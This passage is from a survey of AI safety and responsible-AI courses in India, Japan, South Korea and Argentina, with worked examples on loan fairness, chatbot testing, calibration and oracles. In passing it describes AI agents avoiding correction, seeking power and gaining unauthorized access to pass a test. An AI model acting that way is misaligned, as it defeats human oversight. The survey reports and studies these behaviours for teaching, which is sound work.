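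Oversight may also weaken as trust grows. *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that trusting others means relying on them without checking what they do, and that few people will be inquisitive about a system they trust. A caseworker who has seen 500 good recommendations is likely to look less closely at the next one. The argument about the off switch also suggests that a more capable agent might have a reason to avoid correction, in which case oversight would depend on the system it is supposed to control.

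The objection is stronger than the defence. The guidelines are broad enough to cover unintended goals but give no method for detecting them, so a system can pass all seven requirements, as people would check them in practice, and still have the wrong goal. Certifying the system's robustness wouldn't help, because it would prove only that the bad recommendations are stable.

Some of the engineering in these courses helps. If the office had defined an operational design domain that included the old rule, the rule change would have been a reason to stop and test again. The Graz lecture on monitoring covers ways to detect that new data differs from the training data, which might have revealed the change. Neither method would detect specification gaming, because a system can exploit a bad reward under the same conditions it trained in. Validation might detect it if someone asked the jobseekers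 a year later whether they had found work.

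## Responsible and safe AI courses in India

In India, the free online course "Responsible and Safe AI Systems" covers both discrimination and loss of control, which students in Europe usually need two courses to study. It enrolled 11,880 people in 2024, the largest published enrolment of any course described so far.

### The NPTEL course

The course runs on the National Programme on Technology Enhanced Learning (NPTEL), India's national platform for open university courses, many of them from the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs). *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* (Kumaraguru, Ravindran and Rajkumar, 2024) outlines the first known run, from 22 July to 11 October 2024. Kumaraguru works at IIIT Hyderabad, a technical university, and the other two work at IIT Madras. All three taught in English, and they recommended some knowledge of machine learning but did not require it.

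| Weeks | Main topics |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Recent progress in AI, toxic and biased output, adversarial examples, misuse, rogue AGI, principles of responsible AI |
| 3–4 | Data poisoning, explaining a model's decisions, mechanistic interpretability |
| 5–6 | Privacy and fairness |
| 7–8 | Tools for measuring bias, laws in India and abroad, AGI, power-seeking and deception |
| 9–10 | AI in law, health care and education, policy |
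| 11–12 | Panel discussions, an interview with prominent guests, a discussion of research papers |

The first two weeks divide risks into "imminent" ones (bias and badly specified goals) and "long-term" ones (misuse, misgeneralisation and rogue AGI, meaning a general AI that has escaped human control). The division is debatable, since people already misuse AI and the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun had already misgeneralised.

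One topic in these weeks is attacks on Go programs that play better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent that beat such a program by steering it into positions it misjudged, even though the opponent would lose to a decent amateur. The example is useful in a safety course because it shows that a system can be excellent on average and still have a weakness that nobody would expect from its results.

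Weeks 3 and 4 cover mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, along with criticisms of relying on it for safety.

The course covers loss of control mainly in weeks 7 and 8, along with auditing tools, informed consent, the future of work and several laws, including India's data protection act. NPTEL counts a 12-week course as 36 hours, so these two weeks amount to about six hours, and AGI and power-seeking may get only one or two of them.

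Assignments make up 25% of the final score and an in-person exam, which costs 1,000 rupees, makes up 75%. A certificate requires at least 10 of the 25 marks for assignments and 30 of the 75 for the exam, so someone with full marks on the assignments and 29 on the exam fails. Only the best 8 of 12 assignments count, so a learner can earn a certificate without doing the ones on privacy, fairness or AGI.

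The course ran again from July to October 2025. A certificate from that run, NPTEL's *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* (2025), has an unlabelled number, 5335. A second learner's certificate from NPTEL has the same number, so it must describe the course, and is probably the number of people who earned a certificate.

A 2026 run of the course is unconfirmed. The 12-week courses for the 2026 semester were due to start on 20 July, according to Kumar (2026). In April, the engineering college SIT still listed the course among its suggested online electives for final-year students (*Scheme and Syllabus VII to VIII Sem AIML*, 2026).

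### The campus course it grew from

Kumaraguru had first planned the course for students at his own university. IIIT Hyderabad's *Syllabus for Courses of Spring 2024* (2023) describes a four-credit course open to undergraduates, master's students and doctoral students, with five modules:

1. AI capabilities and risks
2. Adversarial robustness
3. Transparency
4. Artificial general intelligence
5. AI governance and careers in safety research

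The module on AGI covers power-seeking, deception, goal misgeneralisation and scalable oversight. The syllabus lists three English-language courses as inspiration. One is from Princeton, and another is the alignment course from AI Safety Fundamentals, whose AGI curriculum was also a source for the course at ENS Ulm.

The campus course leaves out fairness, privacy and inequality because a colleague, Sujit Gujar, already taught them. IIIT Hyderabad also offered courses on human rights and on values that semester, so its students could get a broad education by combining courses. Online learners' own colleges may not offer similar courses, which is a good reason for the NPTEL version to include privacy and fairness.

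The online version also leaves out the last two of the campus syllabus's five learning outcomes, which are about designing experiments and practising safety techniques in a project. The first three appear almost word for word on the NPTEL page. On campus, the project and the report, blog post and video about it make up half of the mark, and the grading plan has no final exam.

Staffing probably explains the change. IIIT Hyderabad's page for the 2024 online run lists two teaching assistants, or one for every 5,940 people enrolled, which is too few to supervise thousands of projects.

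The campus course is still running, or was until recently. IIIT Hyderabad's *RSAI Course Materials* mentions student projects from a spring 2026 edition.

### Courses at Kharagpur, Kanpur and Palakkad

IIT Kharagpur teaches safety and fairness separately. Its page for the spring 2026 safety course lists 17 topics, almost all about language models. Several are methods of changing a model's behaviour, such as task vectors. A task vector is the change in each of a model's parameters after further training. If training on insults raises one parameter from 0.50 to 0.58, its entry in the task vector is +0.08. Subtracting that from the original value gives 0.42, and doing the same for every parameter can make the model less insulting.

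Another topic is activation patching, a method of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. If copying one value turns "Paris" into "Rome", that part of the model probably carries information about the country. The course also covers the "alignment paradox", the claim that teaching a model to tell good behaviour from bad makes it easier for an attacker to reverse the two.

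Fairness is the main subject of a separate Kharagpur course. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI and Ethics*, lists fair classification, fair ranking and fairness in food delivery as topics, along with a programming project. Mukherjee also teaches the safety course, so differences in lecturers' expertise don't fully explain why the two subjects are taught separately.

IIT Kanpur's "Ethics in AI" is closer to an alignment course than its title suggests. Saha's proposal for the course, *Ethics in AI*, dated 12 May 2026, sets out 14 lectures of 50 minutes each, less than 12 hours in total. Three lectures cover alignment, including RLHF, and only two cover the principles of ethics, along with robustness and safety. However, the summary for the course booklet gives the aim as identifying and removing bias.

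The Kanpur proposal probably borrows from the NPTEL outline, because both list many of the same risks in nearly the same order. Among laws and policies, the NPTEL course lists a "US presidential declaration", while the Kanpur proposal lists "US Presidential Elections", which is probably a copying error.

Saha's copy has no signature or decision on the approval line. An undated version by Ray Chowdhury, in *Ethics in AI*, has the same lectures, and its approval line is also blank. Both give the course type as "DC" for undergraduates in intelligent systems, which probably means the department would make it compulsory for them. The undated version would also have admitted postgraduates and computer science students. The university may have approved the course since.

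IIT Palakkad's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* is older and doesn't cover alignment. The 42-hour course devotes nine hours each to fairness, interpretability and privacy, and the rest to the basics of AI, ethics and auditing, and case studies such as hiring and medical diagnosis. Sahely Bhadra taught it in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in early 2023, the latest run listed on the course page.

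CS6103 has a more even mix of topics. Agarwal (2025) describes it as an advanced course on human-centred AI, but his page gives neither an official title nor a university. The schedule has no class on 14 March because of Holi, which is consistent with an Indian university. Agarwal planned two sessions each on alignment, fairness, privacy, interpretability and causality. Other sessions covered crowdsourcing, recommendation systems and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

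| Course | Fairness | Training for alignment | Loss of control | Latest known run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPTEL | Two weeks, shared with privacy | Not listed | Parts of weeks 1–2 and 7–8 | July–October 2025 |
| IIIT Hyderabad (campus) | Left to another course | A tutorial | Most of one module | Spring 2026 |
| IIT Kharagpur (safety) | Left to another course | Several topics | Scalable oversight and superalignment | Spring 2026 |
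| IIT Kanpur | Part of two lectures | Three lectures | Not listed | Proposed May 2026 |
| IIT Palakkad | 9 of 42 hours | Not listed | Not listed | January–May 2023 |
| CS6103 | Two sessions | Two sessions | Not listed | January–May 2025 |

Superalignment, in the Kharagpur row, means aligning systems that are more capable than the people supervising them.

Private universities teach related material too. Banerjee and Thakkar (2025) taught a four-credit course at Ashoka University on machine learning, including its use in decisions about people and policy.

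### Group fairness in a loan decision

A group fairness measure compares how a system treats whole groups of people. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. It approves 120 of 200 applicants from group A and 42 of 100 from group B. The simplest measure is the difference between the approval rates:

P(approved | A) − P(approved | B) = 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18.

Demographic parity would make this zero. Some auditors use the ratio instead, which is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Under a rule of thumb from American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The bank would have to approve 48 people from group B to reach 0.8, and 60 to reach parity.

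The Palakkad syllabus lists three points at which a developer can reduce such a gap: before, during and after training. Suppose the bank wants to train a new model on these 300 decisions. It approved 162 people in all, or 54%. If approval had been independent of group, 54 people from group B would have received loans instead of 42. Before training, the developer can correct for this by giving each old decision a weight:

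weight = number expected under independence / actual number.

| | Expected | Actual | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 108 | 120 | 0.90 |
| A, rejected | 92 | 80 | 1.15 |
| B, approved | 54 | 42 | 1.29 |
| B, rejected | 46 | 58 | 0.79 |

With these weights, both groups have an approval rate of 54% in the training data. The new model may still approve them at different rates if, for example, their incomes differ.

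During training, the developer can add a penalty for unequal rates. After training, the bank can set different cut-offs, such as a credit score of 600 for group A and 560 for group B. An applicant from group B with a score of 580 then gets a loan, while an applicant from group A with the same score doesn't. This violates individual fairness, the requirement to treat similar people similarly, which is also taught at Palakkad. With these applicants, the bank probably can't have both equal rates and a single cut-off.

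Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. Suppose equal numbers of men and women from two castes apply. The bank approves 70% of the men and 50% of the women from the first caste, and 50% of the men and 70% of the women from the second. The approval rate is 60% for each caste and each sex, but a woman from the first caste has a much lower chance of approval than a man from that caste.

An Indian bank may not be able to calculate the measure for caste, since its forms may not ask about caste. The model can still be unfair without that question, because a surname or an address can reveal much the same information.

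Ravindran says that different sectors need different definitions. *Responsible Computing*, Kumar's summary of one of Ravindran's talks, gives his example that gender is important in designing health systems but may not be in a system that grants loans based on credit scores. This is reasonable advice about what information to give the model, but it would be poor advice for an auditor, because a lending model can disadvantage women even if gender isn't one of its inputs.

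### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later gave it its name. The argument about the off switch is one case of it. In general form, it runs as follows:

1. A capable agent has some final goal and chooses the steps that it expects to serve that goal best.
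2. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for most final goals.
3. A sufficiently capable agent can recognise this and can find ways to get them.
4. Therefore, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any final goal has a reason to seek power, even if nobody gave it power as a goal.

A toy example supports the second premise. An agent comes to a fork where the left path leads to a single outcome and the right path leads to a room with three doors, each with a different outcome. If the agent's favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the four, the right path is better three times out of four. With 99 doors, it is better 99 times out of 100. Being switched off is like taking the left path, since it leaves the agent with only one outcome. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind.

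The main objection is that developers don't pick an agent's goals at random. Training selects for particular behaviour, so the share of all possible goals that favour power is weak evidence about the goals that trained systems have. If training made 95 out of 100 agents prefer the outcome on the left, adding more doors on the right would hardly matter. The first premise is also doubtful for a chatbot, which may follow learned habits and rules without pursuing any single goal across conversations. Power also has drawbacks, and a program that only has to translate a menu gains nothing by taking over a data centre.

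Defenders can reply that companies now train agents on long, difficult tasks, where extra access and time often help, so training could unintentionally reward power-seeking. The agents that broke into Hugging Face partly fit this reply, because they gained unauthorized access in order to pass a test. But their aim was narrow, and the incident isn't evidence of a general drive for power.

The objection defeats the argument as a prediction that nearly every capable AI will seek power, but the argument still supports the weaker claim that developers can't rule out power-seeking just because they never asked for it. That is enough to justify testing for power-seeking, and arguably enough to justify teaching the argument.

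A student with the bank's records can calculate the gap in approval rates in a few minutes, but there is no such calculation for power-seeking. The student instead has to judge which premises hold for a given system, or design situations in which an agent could gain from disobeying. The NPTEL outline lists fairness and instrumental convergence but doesn't show how deeply the lectures cover either.

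### The Centre for Responsible AI

Much of this teaching is connected to the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras. IIT Madras (2023) announced the centre on 15 May 2023, with one million US dollars from Google. Ravindran heads it, and Kumaraguru is a fellow there.

The centre and its parent school offer versions of the subject for several audiences. In June 2024 IIT Madras hosted a two-week summer school for students who wanted to do advanced research. ACM India (2024) lists bias, interpretability and machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of certain training data from a model, among the summer school's topics. Applicants had to be selected and then pay a fee to attend.

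IIT Madras' *Responsible AI Tour* costs industry leaders 23,600 rupees, including 18% tax, while the NPTEL exam costs 1,000. Another fellow of the centre teaches an eight-week NPTEL course on AI, law and justice. NALSAR's *NPTEL Online Certification Courses* lists it among the reruns for July 2026.

The centre also trains government officials to build, buy and expand responsible AI systems. *IIT Madras, Google launch AI capacity-building course for government officials* (Ammad, 2025) reports that Google and the Digital Futures Lab, a research organisation, are partners in the programme. The arrangement is awkward because Google sells AI services that those officials might buy. This doesn't show that the teaching favours Google, but a published syllabus would help outsiders check.

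Most of the centre's student courses seem to date from 2024. CeRAI's *Events* lists a summer school and a new responsible AI course for that year. The new course may be the NPTEL one, since *Education*, the list from CeRAI's parent school, WSAI, gives both the same date, 24 May 2024. For 2025 and 2026, *Events* lists mainly conferences and symposiums, but it may not include every course.

### Caste, language and Indian examples

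Ravindran argues that India can't simply adopt American ideas of bias. The United States might focus on race, but India also has to consider caste, religion and language.

His centre has produced material that would suit such teaching. IIT Madras (2025) describes IndiCASA, a dataset of about 2,500 sentences containing stereotypes and their opposites about caste, gender, religion, disability and socioeconomic status. Language models generated variations on sentences from an earlier Indian dataset, and specialists in linguistics and social science reviewed them.

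A class could use the sentences to test a model. One version of a sentence might describe a student from a lower caste failing an exam, and the other the same student coming top. If the model rates the first version as more probable in nearly every such pair, it has probably learned the stereotype. However, the dataset is small for this purpose, because its 2,500 sentences cover five categories, an average of 500 each, and India has thousands of castes.

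The centre also has a tool for testing chatbots, with more than 400 test cases in several Indian languages. Testing in several languages matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Tamil. A third project, a report on delivery and other gig workers, found that workers believed a human was making decisions that an algorithm made. The report would be a good case for a class on transparency, since people can't challenge an automated decision if they don't know it is automated.

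None of the syllabuses above mentions the dataset, the testing tool or the report. Most were written before the centre launched all three in October 2025, and lecturers may use unlisted material. The NPTEL course does include Indian data protection law and an item called "Indian context". Mukherjee's fairness course lists two well-known American studies near the start: ProPublica's report on software that predicts reoffending, and Gender Shades, which found that commercial face analysis made the most errors on darker-skinned women.

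CeRAI's *Safe-Ai* lists a project on whether large language models are ready for legal work in India. The project would fit the NPTEL week on AI in law.

### What the enrolment figures show

The course enrolled 11,880 people in 2024, which is unusually many. By comparison, CeSIA says about 100 ENS students a year use its materials, and the elective that Phan and colleagues teach in Japan had 35 students. NPTEL also allows colleges without an AI safety lecturer to offer the subject, because their students and teachers can enrol through a local chapter. In April 2025 NPTEL counted more than 6,600 colleges with such chapters. Loyola College's *NPTEL-SWAYAM* (2025), for example, tells students and teachers to select the college on the form so that NPTEL can link them to it.

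But enrolling is free, so the number who registered for the exam is more informative. For this course, 5,114 people registered, or 43% of those enrolled. As of April 2025, NPTEL as a whole had 5.36 million exam registrations and more than 31.3 million enrolments, a rate of about 17%. People who chose this course seem to have been more committed than usual, or to have had more to gain from a certificate.

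Learners may well have had a practical reason to take the course. The certificate lists a recommended three or four credits, and colleges such as SIT accept the course as an elective. For teachers, a 12-week course can count as one and a half faculty development programmes, the short courses that Indian lecturers take as training. Some learners may have picked this course mainly because it fitted their timetable.

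Some of the 5,114 people who registered for the exam may have dropped out before taking it. Registration closed on 16 August 2024, at the end of the fourth week and before the lectures on fairness, privacy and AGI, while the exam was on 2 November. NPTEL's course page doesn't list how many people took the exam or passed.

If 5335 is the number of certificates in 2025, at least that many people took the exam that year, which is more than registered the year before. That would be good evidence that the course grew and that people finished it, but weak evidence of learning, since 40% on the exam is enough to pass. One of the two learners passed with 33.75 of the 75 exam marks (45%) after scoring 89% on the assignments. Two certificates are too few to tell how typical this gap is, but it might mean that the assignments were easier than the exam or that learners had help with them.

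The provider supplied all these figures, and none compares what students knew before and after the course. NPTEL could easily measure this by asking the same few questions in the first week and in the exam, such as whether the loan model above is fair and what an auditor would need to know to decide. For the campus course, the students' project reports are better evidence, because an outsider can read one and judge whether the experiment makes sense.

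## Ethics and AI literacy in Japan and South Korea

Phan and colleagues report that Japanese universities mostly teach students to discuss AI's effects on society or to use AI sensibly. They found fewer courses on testing AI systems for failures, so they built one at Shibaura Institute of Technology, a private university in Tokyo.

### Discussing, using and testing AI

Suppose a Tokyo ward office introduces a chatbot to answer residents' questions about taxes, schools and health insurance, and the chatbot sometimes invents deadlines. An ethics class would discuss whether the office should still cut its counter staff and who should pay when a resident misses a real deadline. It might also discuss whether the errors most harm people who read little Japanese.

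AI literacy is the basic knowledge needed to use AI systems and recognise their risks. A literacy class would teach residents to check the deadline on the office's website and to keep their tax number out of the chat.

Testing the chatbot takes a different skill. The tester has to write suitable questions, decide what counts as a wrong answer and measure how often the chatbot gives one. Being careful protects one resident from the invented deadline, but a tester can get the chatbot fixed for everyone. The class then has to return to ethics, because the tester can't calculate how many wrong answers a public office may accept.

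University rules on generative AI are mostly about using it sensibly. *A Framework for Developing University Policies on Generative AI Governance* (2025) compares the guidelines of 27 Japanese, 31 American and 6 Chinese universities. The Japanese guidelines focus on security and copyright, with less coverage of social and cultural risks. A student could follow all of these rules without considering the questions covered in an ethics course.

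### The scan of Japanese courses

Phan and colleagues published their scan in the proceedings of AAAI-26, an AI conference held in Singapore in January 2026. They rated nine courses and programmes on whether students get structured practice in technical safety, such as attacking a model, auditing it for bias or repeating a published experiment. Of the six entries from outside Japan, three were rated "yes", one "partial" and two "limited". All three Japanese entries were rated "limited", although the practice at Tsukuba varies between courses.

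Three entries are little evidence, and one of them is a set of non-credit seminars at Tokyo and Kyoto. The paper also rates the foreign courses more favorably in its text than in its table. The text rates them all as "yes" or between "partial" and "yes", but the table rates Princeton and MIT as "limited".

The comparison is also uneven. The foreign entries include computer science courses at Stanford, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, while the University of Tokyo's main entry is a course on social justice. *AI and Social Justice* (University of Tokyo, 2026) states that it "is not a computer science course". The 2026 edition ran for two weeks from 29 June, required no knowledge of AI and covered topics such as bias against minorities. A better comparison would use courses taught by the university's computer scientists.

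Their graduate school appears to teach all three skills. The University of Tokyo (2026) describes one course in which students write case studies about AI for secondary schools, with notes for the teachers, and try them out in a mock lesson. They may use generative AI for this if they state how they used it. Another course introduces AI to users from fields such as literature, law and medicine, and requires no advanced mathematics or programming. A third is a discussion course, and one suggested theme is how people's role might change if AI became more intelligent than they are.

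The same school has a course on testing, judging by its title. University of Tokyo's *IST Course List* (2026) includes "Trustworthiness Assurance for Data-Driven AI Software Systems", a two-credit course taught in English by Lei Ma. In *Creating a quality assurance methodology to ensure trustworthiness*, Autoware, a group that develops open-source software for self-driving cars, describes Ma's research as the testing, analysis and repair of AI systems. The course may well cover these topics.

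The Institute of Science Tokyo offers a clearer example, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026), taught by Jun Sakuma. The course has seven classes, each with a lecture and an exercise. Four cover fairness, privacy, attacks and explanations for classification models, and two cover privacy and attacks for language models. Science Tokyo (2023) already listed the course two years before Phan and colleagues did their scan. It has probably shrunk since then. The university writes the credits as "200" in 2023 and "100" in 2026, which seems to mean two credits and then one.

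Sakuma also helps teach Science Tokyo's *Advanced Data Science and Artificial Intelligence 3* (2026), which is hard to classify. Most of its seven classes cover ethics, law, privacy and regulation, but one covers explaining a model's decisions and another covers fairness in machine learning. The other teachers include a specialist in AI ethics and law from Sony and a former economy ministry official.

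What students produce is a better guide to these courses than their titles.

| Course in 2026 | What students produce | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
| AI and Social Justice, Tokyo | Presentations and a paper of 5–10 pages | Discussing AI |
| AI in society, Tokyo | Teaching materials for secondary schools | Discussing AI |
| AI for users, Tokyo | Presentations after trying tools such as ChatGPT | Using AI |
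| Advanced Data Science and AI 3, Science Tokyo | Class assignments and reports | Discussing AI, with some technical methods |
| Responsible AI, Science Tokyo | Answers to questions in class and a final report | Technical methods, including attacks and defences |
| Trustworthiness Assurance, Tokyo | Not listed | Probably testing AI |

The scan therefore missed at least one technical course, and probably two, in Tokyo alone. This doesn't refute its conclusion that such courses are comparatively rare in Japan. Its entries for Kyoto and Tsukuba are unconfirmed because the current catalogues of both universities have not yet been searched, and either university may also offer technical courses.

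Ethics teaching is growing as well. In July 2026 the University of Tokyo, SoftBank and LINE Yahoo invited applications for a programme called 責任あるAI倫理の創造と持続可能な未来構築 ("Creating responsible AI ethics and building a sustainable future"), which runs until March 2029. It offers lectures for the university's students and SoftBank's employees, small workshops, and field trips to local governments. It aims to build ethics into research and product design. The announcement doesn't mention academic credit or testing of AI systems.

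### The Shibaura course

Phan's course, "Artificial Intelligence: Applications & Safety", is a graduate elective for scientists and engineers that is also open to exchange students, including undergraduates. In 2024 its 35 students worked in seven groups. A typical three-and-a-half-hour session had 100 minutes of lectures or guest talks, an hour of group discussion, and half an hour in which the groups presented their conclusions and questioned each other.

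The course starts with how AI works and only then turns to safety:

- Weeks 1 and 2 cover machine learning and the simpler generative models.
- In week 3, a guest explains how to build a transformer, and the teachers give an overview of alignment.
- Week 4 has the midterm presentations and a talk on corrigibility, meaning whether an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down.
- Weeks 5 and 6 cover the main problems of alignment, along with constitutional AI, interpretability tools, benchmarks and governance.
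- In week 7, the groups present their final projects and hand in a report.

Much of week 5 is about outer and inner alignment. Specification gaming, as with the circling boat, is a failure of outer alignment, while goal misgeneralisation, as with the agent that ran past the coin, is a failure of inner alignment.

Phan and colleagues left out programming so that students of any background could learn to reason about failures. They argue that this skill is useful in research, product reviews and policy work. For the midterm, each group chooses one failure, suggests how to test for it and proposes one or two remedies. The final project also requires students to identify who could be harmed, set a standard for success and justify the remedy.

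The sources differ on how the course is marked. Phan and colleagues report that attendance counts for 20%, the midterm for 30% and the final project for 50%. The official syllabus, Shibaura Institute of Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists presentations and discussion at 50% each.

That syllabus lists three goals: to understand the basics of AI, to know its applications and to think critically about ethics and safety. It never mentions that students plan tests, so somebody scanning Japanese catalogues might classify the course as ethics with some machine learning. Other courses may also teach more testing than their descriptions suggest.

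### What the students reported

At the end of the 2024 course, the university sent all 35 students an anonymous, voluntary questionnaire, and 19 (54%) replied. The results below are numbers of students, calculated from the published percentages.

| Question | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the basics of machine learning | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Learned the range of applications | 16 | 1 | 2 |
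| Learned to reason about ethics and safety | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Satisfied with the course | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Took an active part | 15 | 1 | 3 |

In Phan and colleagues' summary, about 80% of respondents reported at least some achievement on each learning question, and 84% were satisfied. Each learning question had two negative answers (about 10%), all of them "not at all achieved".

They suggest three reasons for the negative answers. Some students arrived knowing very little machine learning and found it hard to contribute until week 3 or 4. The schedule was dense, so anyone who missed an early session struggled to catch up. A few students had expected to write code. In the written comments, some students asked for more technical content, while others wanted fewer guest talks and more time for discussion.

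In response to these complaints, the teachers plan to give students two or three short videos and a quiz before the course begins. They would add demonstrations of five to eight minutes, such as a prompt injection, without asking students to program anything. They would also give quieter students set roles in discussions, and cut the guest talks to one or two so that the groups could work through a single case from start to finish.

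Later syllabuses show some of this. The 2024 syllabus names three guest speakers. Shibaura's 2025 and 2026 syllabuses name only two, in addition to a lecturer at Phenikaa University in Vietnam. He teaches the introduction to machine learning in the first two of the 14 class slots, and his own students join the discussion online. The required background has changed from linear algebra and calculus to basic machine learning, which may also help with the uneven start. The videos and demonstrations don't appear in either syllabus, but teachers often leave such details out.

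The survey is weak evidence that the course works. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to reply, and that students were rating their own learning. Sixteen of the 35 students did not reply. The true share who learned something would be 46% (16 of 35) if none of them had, and 91% (32 of 35) if all of them had.

There was also no test before and after the course, so nobody knows how much the students could already do. The answers to the three learning questions are very similar, possibly because students who enjoyed the course gave high marks throughout. Phan and colleagues conclude that their design is "both feasible and effective". The survey supports the claim that it is feasible, but showing that it is effective would require a comparison.

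A more basic problem is that no rating question covered whether students had learned to plan a test, the skill that was supposed to set this course apart. The three learning questions match the official syllabus goals instead. The best evidence that students learned the skill is one group's final project, which became a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. That is impressive, but it is one group out of seven, and its members may already have been strong researchers. The teachers plan to add tests before and after the course and to grade reports against fixed criteria, which would give outsiders much better evidence of what students learn.

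### An exercise in the course's format

The ward office's chatbot would make a reasonable project for a Shibaura group. The details and numbers here are invented.

The chatbot makes up an answer when the office's handbook doesn't contain one. A resident who believes a false deadline may pay a penalty or lose a benefit, and newcomers to Japan are especially at risk because they are less likely to notice the mistake.

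To test for this, the group writes 100 questions that the handbook doesn't answer, such as the deadline for a grant that the office doesn't offer. The correct response is to say so and refer the resident to the staff. The group also writes 100 questions that the handbook does answer, because otherwise a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score.

The group has to set the standard before seeing any results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the chatbot meets. It decides that the chatbot may invent answers to at most 5% of the unanswerable questions and needlessly refuse to answer at most 10% of the others.

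As a remedy, the group proposes that the chatbot must find a supporting passage in the handbook before it answers, and otherwise pass the question to the staff. At Shibaura the exercise could end there, because students only have to plan the test. Running it might give these results:

| | Limit | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented answers, out of 100 | 5 | 18 | 3 |
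| Needless refusals, out of 100 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The remedy fixed the original problem, but the chatbot now refuses too often, perhaps because residents use different words from the handbook and it can't find the right passage. The group could add common synonyms to the handbook and repeat the test, preferably with new questions, since a remedy designed around the old ones might work only on those.

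Even the three invented answers are less reassuring than they look. Suppose the chatbot's true rate were exactly 5%. The probability of seeing three or fewer inventions in 100 questions would be

P(X ≤ 3) = Σ C(100, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 3,

which is about 26%. A chatbot right at the limit would therefore do this well in about one test out of four. If the group wrote 400 questions and found 12 inventions, the observed rate would still be 3%, but the same probability would fall to about 4%.

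A student who only plans the test could easily overlook both the extra refusals and the role of luck. This is a reason to add the demonstrations that Phan and colleagues want, and perhaps to have students run the test themselves, since typing 200 questions into a chatbot takes patience but no programming.

### KAIST and the missing South Korean catalogues

Another remedy would be for the chatbot to decline to answer any question it is unsure about. That works only if its confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. How well confidence matches accuracy is one of the main topics of a course at KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university.

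KAIST's *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, taught by Seong Joon Oh in spring 2026, has four lectures on uncertainty, three on explaining a model's decisions and three on generalisation, meaning how well a model performs on data unlike its training data. Students must have passed a deep learning course. They program the methods in practical exercises. Assignments count for 40% of the mark, a final presentation for 40% and participation for 20%.

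A common way to measure whether a model's confidence is accurate is the expected calibration error. The tester groups the answers by how confident the model was, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

error = Σ (nᵢ / N) · |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|,

where nᵢ is the number of answers in group i and N is the total. Suppose the ward's chatbot gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The average hides where the problem is. The chatbot is accurate about its doubtful answers and much too sure of the others, so passing on only the doubtful ones would leave 30 wrong answers in place.

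The KAIST course is technical, and its students carry out work that Shibaura's students only plan. It is narrower in other ways. Alignment, attacks and fairness don't appear in its lecture titles, although the session on "advanced topics" might cover them.

The course also teaches sensible use of AI, but through its rules rather than its lectures. Students may use language models, but they are responsible for whatever they hand in. Oh threatens heavy penalties for false statements and invented references, and treats students who can't explain their own work as having cheated.

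None of this shows whether South Korean universities in general favour ethics and literacy, as Phan and colleagues say Japanese ones do. A course from KAIST's AI school would be technical in any case, and the catalogues of Seoul National University and Yonsei University have not been searched. For the Tokyo courses, the answer depended largely on which department's courses the scan included, which is a reason for caution here too.

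## Latin America and other regions

At the University of Buenos Aires (UBA), a large public university in Argentina, what students learn also depends on the department. A computer scientist has approval for a course on the dangers of AGI, a philosopher has offered a seminar on superintelligence, and social scientists offer a diploma on AI and society. Of the Latin American courses found so far, only the AGI course both carries credit and is mainly about AI safety.

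### The Buenos Aires course on AGI safety

On 14 February 2024, the science faculty's council at the Universidad de Buenos Aires approved Sergio Abriola's postgraduate course, "Fundamentos modernos de Artificial General Intelligence Safety", for the first half of that year (*Resolución Consejo Directivo*, 2024). The approval lasts five years. The course takes 64 hours and is worth up to three points towards a doctorate. In a document with the same title as the course, Abriola (2024) repeats the syllabus without giving dates, so it is unclear whether the course has ever run.

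The course is mostly theoretical. It covers RLHF, specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation, instrumental convergence and interpretability, and it includes the orthogonality thesis, which CeSIA generally avoids. It also covers oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, which can be unsafe even though they can't act, because people act on their answers.

Suppose a regulator asks an oracle how many customers will withdraw their savings from a bank next week, and publishes the answer. 1,000 customers would withdraw anyway, and every ten predicted withdrawals frighten nine more people into withdrawing. If the oracle predicts p, the number of withdrawals is

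W = 1,000 + 0.9p.

An oracle rewarded for accuracy looks for a prediction that comes true, which means W = p. The only solution is 10,000. That prediction would be perfectly accurate, but it would also have caused 9,000 of the withdrawals.

The syllabus lists "counterfactual oracles", a proposed remedy. The developers hide some of the oracle's answers at random and score it only on those. Nobody reacts to a hidden answer, so the best prediction is that 1,000 people will withdraw their savings. If the regulator publishes that number, 1,900 people withdraw. The prediction is then wrong, but it does much less damage. The remedy works only for questions that someone can check without having read the oracle's answer.

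The governance part uses game theory to study a "race to the bottom". In this invented example, two companies decide how carefully to test their models, and the numbers are their profits (company A's first).

| | B tests carefully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests carefully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts testing | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each company earns more by cutting its testing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. A fine of 2 for cutting tests would make careful testing the better choice in every case. But if the regulator catches only half of the offenders, the expected fine is 1, and the companies gain nothing from testing carefully.

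### Courses in Colombia, Brazil and La Plata

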